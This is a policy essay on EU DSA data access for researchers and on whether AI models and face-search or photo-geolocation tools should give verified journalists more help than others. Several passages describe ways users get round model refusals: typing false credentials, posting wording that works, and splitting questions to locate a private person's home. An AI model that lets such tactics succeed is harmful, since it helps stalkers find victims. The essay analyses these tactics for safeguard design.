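The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the detailed procedure. Applicants open an account on an EU portal and describe the data they want. Each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but researchers can also ask for data not listed there.

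Each member of a research team applying for data access must provide proof of affiliation, such as an employment contract, and a declaration of independence from commercial interests relevant to the project. The team must name its funders and the amounts, justify the data it requests and the period covered, and explain how it will protect the data. If it wants personal data, it must also give a legal basis under the GDPR and show that it has assessed the risks to the people concerned.

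Researchers in the EU can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is based. If they apply at home, their coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the other. Ireland encourages researchers to apply at home because it expects many applications, and because a Dutch authority, for instance, is better placed to tell whether a Dutch institute is a genuine research organisation.

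The deciding coordinator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) from the application date to either send the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data, or tell the lead researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date, and the regulation does not limit the extension.

The reasoned request sets the start, end and form of access. The platform may transfer files if the data is less sensitive. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a closed system in which researchers analyse the data but cannot take it away. Its operator must give each person a separate login, restrict them to the data in the request and log what each person does.

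These are strong safeguards against misuse, and a face search supplier could copy them. However, the operator can be the platform itself, which might let a company watch how its critics work. An outside operator would avoid that problem.

A platform that objects to the request has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial interests may justify tighter conditions, but they do not automatically justify refusal.

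If the coordinator rejects the objection, the platform has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the proposal to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands. With the original 80 days, these steps can take 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting the platform's objection and the coordinator's answer. Either side can also go to court.

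Researchers, unlike platforms, have no right to mediation. A coordinator may invite the lead researcher to join a mediation that the platform has requested, but an applicant who is refused has to rely on national law. For most platforms, that means Irish law, even if the applicant filed in another country.

Approval is also narrow. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, explains that vetted researchers cannot reuse the data for a second project or show it to the reviewers of their paper. Adding team members requires a new application. The regulator can end access early if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

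For each reasoned request, the portal publishes the topic, the platform, the type of data and the form of access. The public can see what coordinators have approved without necessarily learning the researchers' names. The same rule would be sensible for investigators who face threats.

### Where charities, newsrooms and freelancers stand

Journalists and civil society groups have a much better chance on the public route.

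| Applicant | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Eligible if it meets the conditions | Eligible only if it counts as a research organisation |
| Non-profit newsroom | Eligible if it meets the conditions | Eligible only if it counts as a research organisation |
| Commercial newsroom | Uncertain, because it must show independence from commercial interests | Not eligible on its own |
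| Freelance journalist | Eligible without an institution, if the work meets the conditions | Eligible only with an affiliation to a research organisation |

The term "research organisation" comes from EU copyright law. Coimisiún na Meán says it may include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research to support a public interest mission. A charity with a research department may therefore qualify, but one that mainly campaigns or helps victims probably does not.

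In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch describes asking for Google's data through the German coordinator in the first week of the scheme. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many stay on Google and read the AI summary. If fewer people click through, news sites may lose the traffic that pays for their reporting.

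Newsrooms would find it harder to qualify because their main purpose is to publish news. A reporter or freelancer could join a university team. The regulation accepts forms of legal association other than an employment contract, so a visiting fellowship might be enough. But the project would still have to be research on systemic risks, with no relevant commercial interest. A newspaper that put the results behind a paywall would also break the commitment to publish them free of charge.

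Freelancers do not need to belong to an organisation to use the public route, as the Commission confirmed when it fined the social network X. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the decision also rules out charging researchers or requiring them to live in the EU. An exiled journalist without an employer could qualify, which is more generous than most press card rules. She would still need to show that she can store the data securely, and this may be difficult without an institution's computers and lawyers.

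### The first applications for non-public data

Demand seemed high before the scheme opened. In spring 2025, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), and 103 of them planned to apply within a year. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, including 448 in the first six months.

By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the opening, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that most concerned social media, with topics including illegal content, advertising and AI features. The survey recruited through research networks and was not a forecast, but the difference between its results and the number of applications is still striking.

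The survey also suggests some reasons for it. Asked what might stop them, 58 per cent of respondents named funding, 47 per cent the application process and 45 per cent the compliance requirements. Forty-three per cent worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms, and only 39 per cent had access to a secure processing environment. Since 82 per cent of respondents worked at universities, these obstacles are likely to be worse for small charities.

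A Commission official said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Coordinators had still not approved anyone by mid-September, more than ten months after the opening, according to a summary of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). According to this summary, coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

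Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google. That conflicts with the conference account, and AlgorithmWatch's own page mentions only a request.

### Why Ireland refused a TikTok application

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, two of the applicants, gives the best account of a refusal. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok appeared to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The team asked for posts that TikTok's research service did not reliably provide, and for non-public data such as posts users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

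They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Ireland refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of the seven criteria:

- They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
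- They had not sufficiently justified the data and the time frames.
- They had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the data protection concerns.

The first failure occurred because all three researchers, who worked full time at universities, had sent proof of this in a language that was not an official language of the Irish authority. A translation would have solved the problem. The other four failures were more substantial, although the team had followed the standards that had won its members research grants, and two members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work.

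Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the problems with their application. They applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, and treated the application as a research proposal when it was a legal procedure. They now recommend involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also think a high burden of proof is right for such sensitive data.

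That may be so, but it shows how much the scheme depends on institutional support. If three academics backed by two universities could not meet the standard, a charity with five employees will struggle, even if it counts as a research organisation. Once an application succeeds, the regulator could publish an anonymised version to help other applicants without lowering its standards.

### What the Commission found at X

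The public route has existed since 2023, so there is more evidence about it. Much of that evidence concerns X, which the Commission fined €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for breaches of the rules on researchers' access to public data. The Commission's full reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who consider the DSA a censorship law, released a copy of the decision.

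The published copy hides most of the application numbers but shows that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of applications in May 2024. Marsh and Seiling describe a process that would have been slow even for a company that wanted to help. X had no defined procedure for the first five months and accepted nobody in that time. It later told the Commission that three employees handled applications part-time. They sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave researchers two weeks to do so. They would also ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

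X had argued that the data was sensitive, but it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, without asking whether they were researching systemic risks. It vetted researchers strictly but hardly vetted customers, so protecting users was not its main aim.

The Commission also rejected X's strict reading of the purpose test. X had turned down researchers who could not prove that the data would serve only research on risks in the EU. An American studying foreign interference in several countries' elections could fail the test for including countries outside the EU. According to *Digital Services Act*, an analysis on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission answered that researchers need not prove that the data could serve only one purpose.

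The same applies to face search, since no applicant could prove that the tool has only one use. A supplier that demands certainty in advance will refuse everyone, but it can ask for a credible purpose and check later whether the user kept to it.

The decision also treats a wait of more than two months as an undue delay. It allows eligible researchers to use automated tools to collect public data without the platform's permission. This considerably reduces the platform's control over access, although the platform can still put technical barriers in the way.

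In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok, like X, had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used platforms' own access programmes, two had received everything they asked for, 16 had received part of it, and nine had received nothing.

Some obstacles start with the application form, which each platform designs itself. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* reports that X's form has 11 required fields, while Meta's has 53 questions, including the applicant's date of birth. A shorter form is not necessarily better, since X followed its form with rounds of further questions.

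### The Berlin ruling

A regulator may take years to fine a platform for refusing a researcher access to data, which is too late for someone studying an election. In February 2026, a German court gave researchers a faster remedy.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, wanted X's public data to study online debate before the Hungarian elections. X refused, and the organisation went to court. On 17 February the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, with no limit on the amount. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the winning side.

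The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that Democracy Reporting International was an "activist organization with political objectives". This matters for human rights groups, which usually want the abuses they document to stop.

The court also decided that the organisation could sue in Germany. The judges treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which a claimant can often sue at home. Companies normally face lawsuits where they are based, which for X is Ireland, where few research budgets would cover the cost of litigation.

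Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, though they often do. It was also an interim order, which is available only in urgent cases. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case against X over data on German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. For the Hungarian project, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as the company refused. Researchers without an election date or another reason for urgency would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which takes longer.

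### X's promises and the limits of being let in

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission announced that it had accepted X's plan to correct the breaches (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X's main commitments on research are to screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and change its terms of service so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

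The national coordinators' joint board was more critical, judging the changes only partly adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, cites a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. X had not directly granted access to any of the applicants in the tracker. X is also challenging the Commission's decision in court, and a win could undo the rules behind its promises.

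Researchers who are granted access may still not get useful data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) tested this on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They set up artificial accounts, recorded every post the platforms recommended to those accounts, and looked for the same posts through the official research services.

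Meta's service leaves out accounts with too few followers, and this alone removed 49 per cent of the Instagram posts in the test. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 per cent of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts, which are often the ones a researcher on election interference most needs to see. TikTok's service provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok sends to a user's browser with each post, and omitted most signs of how the company had moderated or promoted the post.

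A photo geolocation supplier could do the same to journalists by approving all of them but giving them an older model, or too few searches to finish an investigation. Anyone auditing such a scheme should therefore count the approvals and also compare what approved users get with what other customers get.

### What ChatGPT's designation opens to researchers

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this category, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. Its developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply.

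From then on, vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's non-public data, for example on how ChatGPT chooses and ranks the sources it cites. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will be able to request publicly accessible data. There may be very little of this, because ChatGPT writes its answers for one user at a time. The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", and it is unclear whether such answers count.

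The designation could also help people who study photo geolocation. A vetted researcher might investigate how often users upload a picture of a private home to find out where it is, and how often ChatGPT tells them. This research would address risks to private life, and possibly gender-based violence. At present, outsiders can test what a model can do with a photograph, but only its developer can see what people ask.

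Whether OpenAI must provide such data depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. People usually upload photographs in the chat, which does not always search the web, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system, whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they acknowledge that this is unsettled. OpenAI could also object that users' conversations are confidential. A request for only aggregate figures would be easier to defend.

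A researcher who applied in early January could wait until about the end of April for a decision, even if the coordinator met its deadline.

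## What AI models do with a claim to be a journalist

A reporter can upload a photograph to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, say she is a journalist, and ask where it was taken or who is in it. She doesn't need approval from a university or a regulator. A stalker can do the same, so the companies that develop these models have to decide which requests to answer for everyone, which to refuse, and whether to give some users more help than others.

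### How well general models locate photographs

Restricting a specialist tool such as GeoSpy achieves less if a general model can locate photographs well. In 2023, OpenAI did not think its model was good enough at this to be a serious worry. It wrote in its *GPTV System Card* that the first version of GPT-4 to accept images could, in most cases, narrow a location no further than the city, so people were less likely to find someone's exact location with the model alone. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers behind the GeoRC test, told Georgia Tech that his team found the models were much better than that.

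Bellingcat's two comparisons in 2025 used its own holiday photos from every continent, including some with no signs or buildings. In June, OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the best model, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. Two months later, Bellingcat tried 24 models on 20 of the photos and scored each answer from 0 to 10, giving a 10 to accurate and specific answers, such as the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark.

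This time Google's AI Mode came first, according to GIJN. It was the only model to identify a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Many older models had placed it in Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. The newer GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking placed it in France.

GPT-5 was clearly worse overall than o4-mini-high, the winner of the June test, but OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5. AI Mode was available only in India, the United Kingdom and the United States at the time, so reporters elsewhere could not simply switch to it.

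These results are more than a year old, and current models are probably better, although a new model can be worse at this task, as GPT-5 was. The tests also provide little evidence about the risk of stalking, because a model could score full marks by naming the neighbourhood, which is enough to check many news photographs but not to find someone's home.

Most of the models invented an answer at least once, and even AI Mode was sometimes confident and wrong. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, comparing the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. The work goes faster, but someone still has to check the result.

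### The developers' rules on faces and locations

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* all restrict the use of faces and the tracking of people, but none has a specific rule on photo geolocation. OpenAI's current version took effect on 20 November 2026, and Google last changed its policy in December 2024.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
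|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No face recognition databases without consent, and no real-time remote biometric identification in public | No facial recognition to target or track people without consent | No use of biometrics without legally required consent |
| Finding or following people | No attempts to monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation | No tracking without consent, and no locating or unmasking anonymous people to harm them | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
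| Exceptions | Case by case, for specific partners | Journalism, unless it serves a banned purpose; tailored contracts for some governments | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or a substantial public benefit |

Anthropic is the only one of the three to mention journalism, but its exception is hard to interpret. A reporter who uses Claude to identify a soldier from his face is doing journalism, but she is also using facial recognition on someone who has not consented, which the policy bans. The exception does not cover journalism that serves a banned purpose. She might reasonably read the policy as either allowing or banning her work.

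Google's exception could cover the same reporter, since the public benefit of naming a war criminal may well outweigh the harm to him. Google doesn't explain in the policy how to ask for an exception or who decides. OpenAI says that in deciding on exceptions it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards, and the partner's commitments to follow the rules. Its only example of an approved use is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A newsroom could ask to become a partner, but a freelancer with one photograph probably would not succeed.

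A model can refuse a request even if the usage policy permits it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to respond, bars them from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. They may give information about public figures if it is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, a model may give a user in Toronto the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number.

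The privacy rule does not mention photographs, but it seems to cover a home address that a model works out from a selfie, because OpenAI tells its models to withhold home addresses. It is less clear whether the name of a stranger in a crowd is private, since people give their names to strangers every day. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* lists none to this rule.

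OpenAI also rules out a "good cause" exception for restricted material, which includes sensitive personal data. A model should not supply new material of this kind even for research that seems legitimate. If ChatGPT follows the rule, claiming to be a journalist will not get someone a private address. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so a reporter may sometimes get the address anyway.

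OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that the new model was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Both results matter to a reporter, because a model could score perfectly on the first test by refusing every question about a photograph.

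### Why a general model is not a face search tool

General models have been much worse at naming people in photographs than at working out where photographs were taken. In 2023, GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Altman had appeared many times in its training data. GPT-4 had no searchable collection of faces like those of Clearview and PimEyes, so it would have been unable to name an unknown soldier even if no rule had forbidden it.

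That protection is weaker if a model can use other tools. A model that can browse the web might find a soldier's picture on a memorial page or in a regimental newsletter, and one connected to a face search service could run a search. The developer's rules then matter more than what the model learned in training.

Blind people, like journalists, can have a good reason to want names. OpenAI tested image input with an app for blind people, which described what was in front of them without naming anyone. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people "just like sighted people do", while dealing with concerns about privacy and bias. A blind woman who wants to know which colleague has walked in has a stronger everyday need for face recognition than most reporters. But a model that names people for her because she says she is blind would have to do the same for anyone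 who makes that claim.

### What a typed claim is worth

The value of a claim depends on how much more often genuine users make it than impostors do. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability,

odds after the claim = odds before × (share of journalists who make it ÷ share of stalkers who make it)

Suppose 95 per cent of journalists would say they are journalists, and 50 per cent of stalkers would too. The claim then multiplies the odds that a request is genuine by 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9. This helps, but only a little if most requests of that type are abusive.

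This example assumes that 1,000 people ask where a private person's selfie was taken, and that 100 are journalists and 900 are stalkers. The last row also assumes that 60 per cent of journalists and 1 per cent of stalkers can get the credential. All these numbers are invented.

| Who gets an answer | Journalists | Stalkers | Share of answers that go to journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
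| People who claim to be journalists, if half of stalkers do | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| People who claim to be journalists, if 90% of stalkers do | 95 | 810 | 10% |
| People with a checked credential | 60 | 9 | 87% |

With the typed claim, 450 stalkers get an answer. The third row shows what happens once stalkers learn that the claim works. Anyone can type it, and people post successful wording online, so the share of stalkers who use it should rise quickly. When that share reaches 95 per cent, the claim gives no information about who is asking.

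The credential is far better at keeping stalkers out, but it excludes 40 journalists, many of whom would be freelancers and volunteers who cannot get press cards.

Extra detail does little to verify a user's claim to be a journalist. A user can name her newspaper, her editor and the article she is working on, and a model with web access can check that a reporter of that name works there. But it cannot confirm that the user is that reporter, since a stalker could copy the name from a byline.

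An admission of bad intent is more believable than a claim to be a journalist. Very few journalists would falsely say that they wanted to find an ex-girlfriend who had blocked them, so a user who says this is almost certainly telling the truth. Consistent with this, OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would give the same information to someone else. Otherwise, the models should usually assume good intentions, and they should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse.

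That last rule makes sense because a question about intent would mostly catch honest people and teach dishonest ones what to say next time. OpenAI makes a similar point about its ban on political persuasion tailored to a particular person. If a model made an exception for users who wanted to be persuaded themselves, anyone could get round the ban by pretending to be the target.

Anthropic bans users from misrepresenting professional credentials, and OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation, so either company could close the account of someone who falsely claims to be a journalist. But it would have to discover the lie first, probably after the impostor had the address. Some users have no account to close, because ChatGPT lets people on the mobile web attach photographs before they sign in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*.

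### What the deploying company can add

Many people use these models through another company's product. For example, a news agency might build a verification tool on OpenAI's technology and add an instruction saying that all users are staff fact-checkers. OpenAI ranks such instructions above anything the user types. This ranking makes sense if the agency controls who can log in, because the agency has then checked who its users are, which the model cannot do.

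The instruction is only as reliable as the company that wrote it, because anyone who can pay for programming access, including a stalker working alone, can write the same one. OpenAI notes that the model cannot detect whether a separate user exists. The developer would have to check the agency, as Clearview checks a police department, before relying on the agency's claims about its staff.

Even an honest agency cannot override the privacy rule. OpenAI places it at the highest level, "root", above instructions from users, from companies that build on its models and from OpenAI's own messages during a conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, which involves copyright, another root rule, a company tells the model that it is a library assistant and may print any book in full. The model should still refuse to print a protected one. By the same reasoning, it should refuse to give users a private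 address even if a company tells it that they are journalists.

The agency's instructions can improve answers that the rules already allow. The agency could tell the model to list at least two possible locations, give the visible evidence for each, and guess a date only if the user asks.

A company that resells a model can also add restrictions. In 2024 Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, barred customers from using them for facial recognition by or for American police departments. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that an earlier version of the terms had banned all users from identifying people by their faces. The newer rule also depended on who was asking, but it excluded the police, whereas Clearview admits them and excludes almost everyone else.

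### What an account can prove

An account gives the developer information that a user cannot change by typing, and OpenAI already uses some of it. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, its models apply stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and dangerous challenges. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

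Both measures give some users less than the standard service. A verified journalist would want more, so mistakes would have different consequences. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a 16-year-old loses access to some content and can complain. If OpenAI mistakes a stalker for a journalist, the error harms the woman he is looking for, and she may never find out why.

Developers can also check identity documents. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users to verify their age or identity in some circumstances. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic may collect an image of a government ID, a photo or video of the user and the geometry of their face. These checks can establish who a user is, but not whether they are a journalist. They would deter some stalkers,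 because their searches would be linked to their real names.

Identity checks would also worry some journalists. A reporter investigating her own government may not want an American company to hold a copy of her passport and an image of her face alongside a list of the soldiers she has asked about.

### Verified access in cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic has programmes for people whose legitimate work sets off its safety filters. It names two, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Applicants who meet a programme's criteria get "adjusted safeguards", so the filters interfere less with their work. The usage policy leaves the criteria to each programme. Neither programme is for identifying faces or locating photographs, though Anthropic presents them only as examples.

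The cyber programme exists because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A security tester looks for the same way into a company's network as a criminal would, so that the company can close it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. A filter that blocked all work on finding and exploiting flaws would also stop the testers.

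Anthropic allows users to test the security of systems they own, systems whose owner has authorised the testing, and systems covered by a published scheme that invites people to report flaws. A vetting body can check these conditions. An attack would harm the owner, so the owner's consent is good evidence that the work is harmless.

In cybersecurity, a signed letter from the system's owner may be enough to show that the work is authorised. Photographs rarely have an equivalent, because the person who could be harmed is the one in the picture, and a journalist cannot ask a soldier for permission to identify him as a suspect in a killing. She can show only that her editor, or perhaps a court, thinks the work is justified. A programme for face search or photo geolocation would therefore need a stricter test of purpose than one for cybersecurity.

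OpenAI vets organisations for one type of image work. In November 2026 it began offering them a free tool that detects images of child sexual abuse, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The tool's stated purpose is detection, which is very different from identifying a child or finding the room where an abuser took a picture. Investigators need those details too, but someone trying to find a victim would need the same information.

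### How access by verified role could work

A developer could combine these pieces by checking a user's role once, attaching the result to the account, and sorting requests by the harm they could do. Everyone could ask about public places, verified users could also make a few sensitive requests, and the model would refuse some requests from everyone. The model would ignore typed claims about a user's role and use only the role recorded on the account.

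OpenAI could tell the model a user's verified role the same way it tells the model the user's age, through a message that users cannot edit. But it would first have to change its privacy rule, because such a message cannot override a root rule like this one. It could move part of the rule to a lower level or add an exception for verified users.

One objection is that harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. A user who wants a woman's address can ask about the roof tiles, then the tram in the background, then which streets have both. Each question looks harmless on its own, so the system would have to consider the whole conversation. OpenAI already has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports testing it on self-harm and violence. Something similar might catch a stalker who spreads questions across conversations, but it would also mean monitoring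 everyone else more closely.

Another objection to verification is that rejected users can go elsewhere. If one company asks for a press credential and another answers everybody, the first has mainly inconvenienced journalists who follow the rules. This is a good reason not to verify people for things that any model will do, such as recognising a famous square, but a weaker reason to give out home addresses, because each refusal still delays a stalker and some stalkers will give up.

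A journalist role would also be too broad because, like a press card, it would cover celebrity photographers as well as war crimes reporters. A developer could assess each applicant's purpose instead, but a reporter with breaking news cannot wait for someone to read her application.

The case for verification depends on the request, as three examples show. Suppose a reporter has a video of shells hitting a market square. The later frames show a soldier near a gun. She also has a selfie that a private person posted the same day.

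### Placing a video of the shelling

A model should answer this request for anyone. The square is public, people have a strong interest in knowing whether the attack happened where a caption says it did, and the answer does not reveal where any particular person lives.

A good answer would give the most likely square, its coordinates and one or two alternatives. It would point to features the reporter can check against satellite images, such as the angle between two streets or the number of arches on a building. It would also include what would rule the location out.

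She should check those features herself, because some may not be in the picture. The models can still be useful. Foeke Postma of Bellingcat told Columbia Journalism Review that they sometimes identify features he might not.

She should also upload the clearest frames as separate pictures, because OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may not analyse the whole of an uploaded video. ChatGPT also ignores the original file's name and metadata, so it will miss any date there that contradicts the caption.

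Verification would add little, though it might get a newsroom higher limits on the number of videos it can check in a day. The one difficult case is an attack still in progress, because the side firing could use an exact location to correct its aim. A developer could delay giving coordinates for very recent footage and exempt verified newsrooms. But models are worse at dating pictures than at locating them, so the delay would often apply to the wrong videos.

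### Naming the soldier

Without credentials from the reporter, the model should not name the soldier from his face. It can describe his uniform, read a unit badge or the number on a vehicle, and explain which units use that equipment. If he wears a name tape, it can read that too, because the reporter could do so herself. These details may lead her to the unit, and an editor can check them more easily than a facial resemblance.

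OpenAI also allows its models to reorganise private information that a user has provided, such as a list of former students with their phone numbers. A reporter who has obtained a unit's roster could therefore ask for a table of names, ranks and dates of service, which would add no names to those she already has.

A model could compare faces for a verified reporter. She would upload the frame and a picture of a man she already suspects, and the model would list the similarities and differences. This is safer than searching billions of faces, because she needs another reason to suspect him first. The model might also help a verified user with a full face search, if the developer had connected it to a search tool and the law allowed it.

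A press credential does not make a match more accurate. If the model names the wrong man, a verified reporter may do him more damage than an anonymous user would, because people are more likely to believe her. A developer that gives verified reporters face search should present the result as a lead, show other candidates, and require the reporter to record what other evidence she has before the model helps her write that the man was where the photo was taken.

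### Finding where the selfie was taken

Relying on a typed claim is most dangerous for this request, because the answer may be a woman's home. If the user has no credentials, the model should not try to work out the address, the building or the street. At most, it could say that the picture appears to show a flat in a southern European city, if that is useful.

The user may reply that the selfie is her own and that she wants to know what it gives away. This is a sensible request, but the model can't verify that the selfie is hers any more than it can verify a profession. It can tell her what to look for in any picture before she posts it, such as the view from a window, a street sign or a parcel label, without locating the selfie. If she says a friend is missing, it can explain how to contact the police or a missing persons charity, who can check her story.

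Verification could justify more help for a narrow purpose. A reporter might need to know whether a witness who says he was in Kharkiv on the day of the shelling posted his selfie from there. The model could compare the picture with the claimed city and say whether it is consistent, inconsistent or inconclusive, without having to find his flat.

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", which means judging whether the answer is safe instead of just accepting or refusing the request. It reports that this made answers to dual-use questions safer and the models much more helpful overall. This approach allows partial answers, such as a city-level check.

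Partial answers can add up, though. If each yes-or-no question halves the number of possible places, 20 questions are enough to pick one home out of a million. The developer would have to limit how many questions a user can ask about each person, but a stalker could get around the limit by uploading a different selfie of the same woman each time. The developer would probably have to compare faces across the pictures to notice that they all showed her.

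## Impostors and misuse by approved users

Even if a supplier verifies journalists or police officers, an impostor may pass the check, someone else may use an approved user's account, or an approved user may search for a purpose they didn't declare, such as looking up an ex-wife. Stricter checks on applicants keep out more impostors, but they do very little to prevent shared logins or misuse by approved users.

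Few cases involving face search are public. Most of the evidence comes from consumer files, police databases and licence-plate readers, which are roadside cameras that record where cars have been.

### The impostors at ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint was an American data broker that sold names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and credit histories to more than 50,000 businesses. In 2005 it acknowledged that the records of more than 163,000 people had been compromised. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had approved customers who lied about their credentials, despite obvious warning signs in their applications. The breach led to at least 800 cases of identity theft, according to a later FTC statement.

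ChoicePoint had told the public that every customer went through a "rigorous credentialing process". The FTC said subpoenas had alerted the company to fraud as far back as 2001, but it did not tighten its approvals, so it accepted impostors as customers, and it did not monitor customers after approving them.

The company settled in 2006 without admitting it had broken the law. It paid $10 million in civil penalties, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. The settlement also required it to verify the businesses that applied for credit reports, visit some of their premises and audit how they used the reports. A face search supplier could do the same with newsrooms, though a freelancer may have no premises to visit.

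No face search or photo geolocation company appears to have had a public case on this scale. Clearview's customers are mostly government agencies, which are fairly hard to impersonate. A supplier that admitted freelancers and small charities would get many more applications from people it had never heard of.

### Accounts used by someone else

In 2026, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired an officer after an audit found 983 searches on her account with Flock Safety, the most prominent American seller of licence-plate readers. Investigators concluded that she had given her login to her husband, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent. Savannah shared its Flock data with more than 1,700 agencies, but not with ICE, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*.

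The husband said he had searched only for people his agency wanted to find. Investigators did not find that the officer had broken Georgia's law on plate data, and she faced no charges. The searches might have passed a check on their purpose, but Savannah had never agreed to give ICE access.

Others have borrowed logins for private reasons. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm suing two cities over their license plate readers, lists an Indianapolis officer charged with using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. When someone uses a colleague's login, the query log records the searches under the colleague's name.

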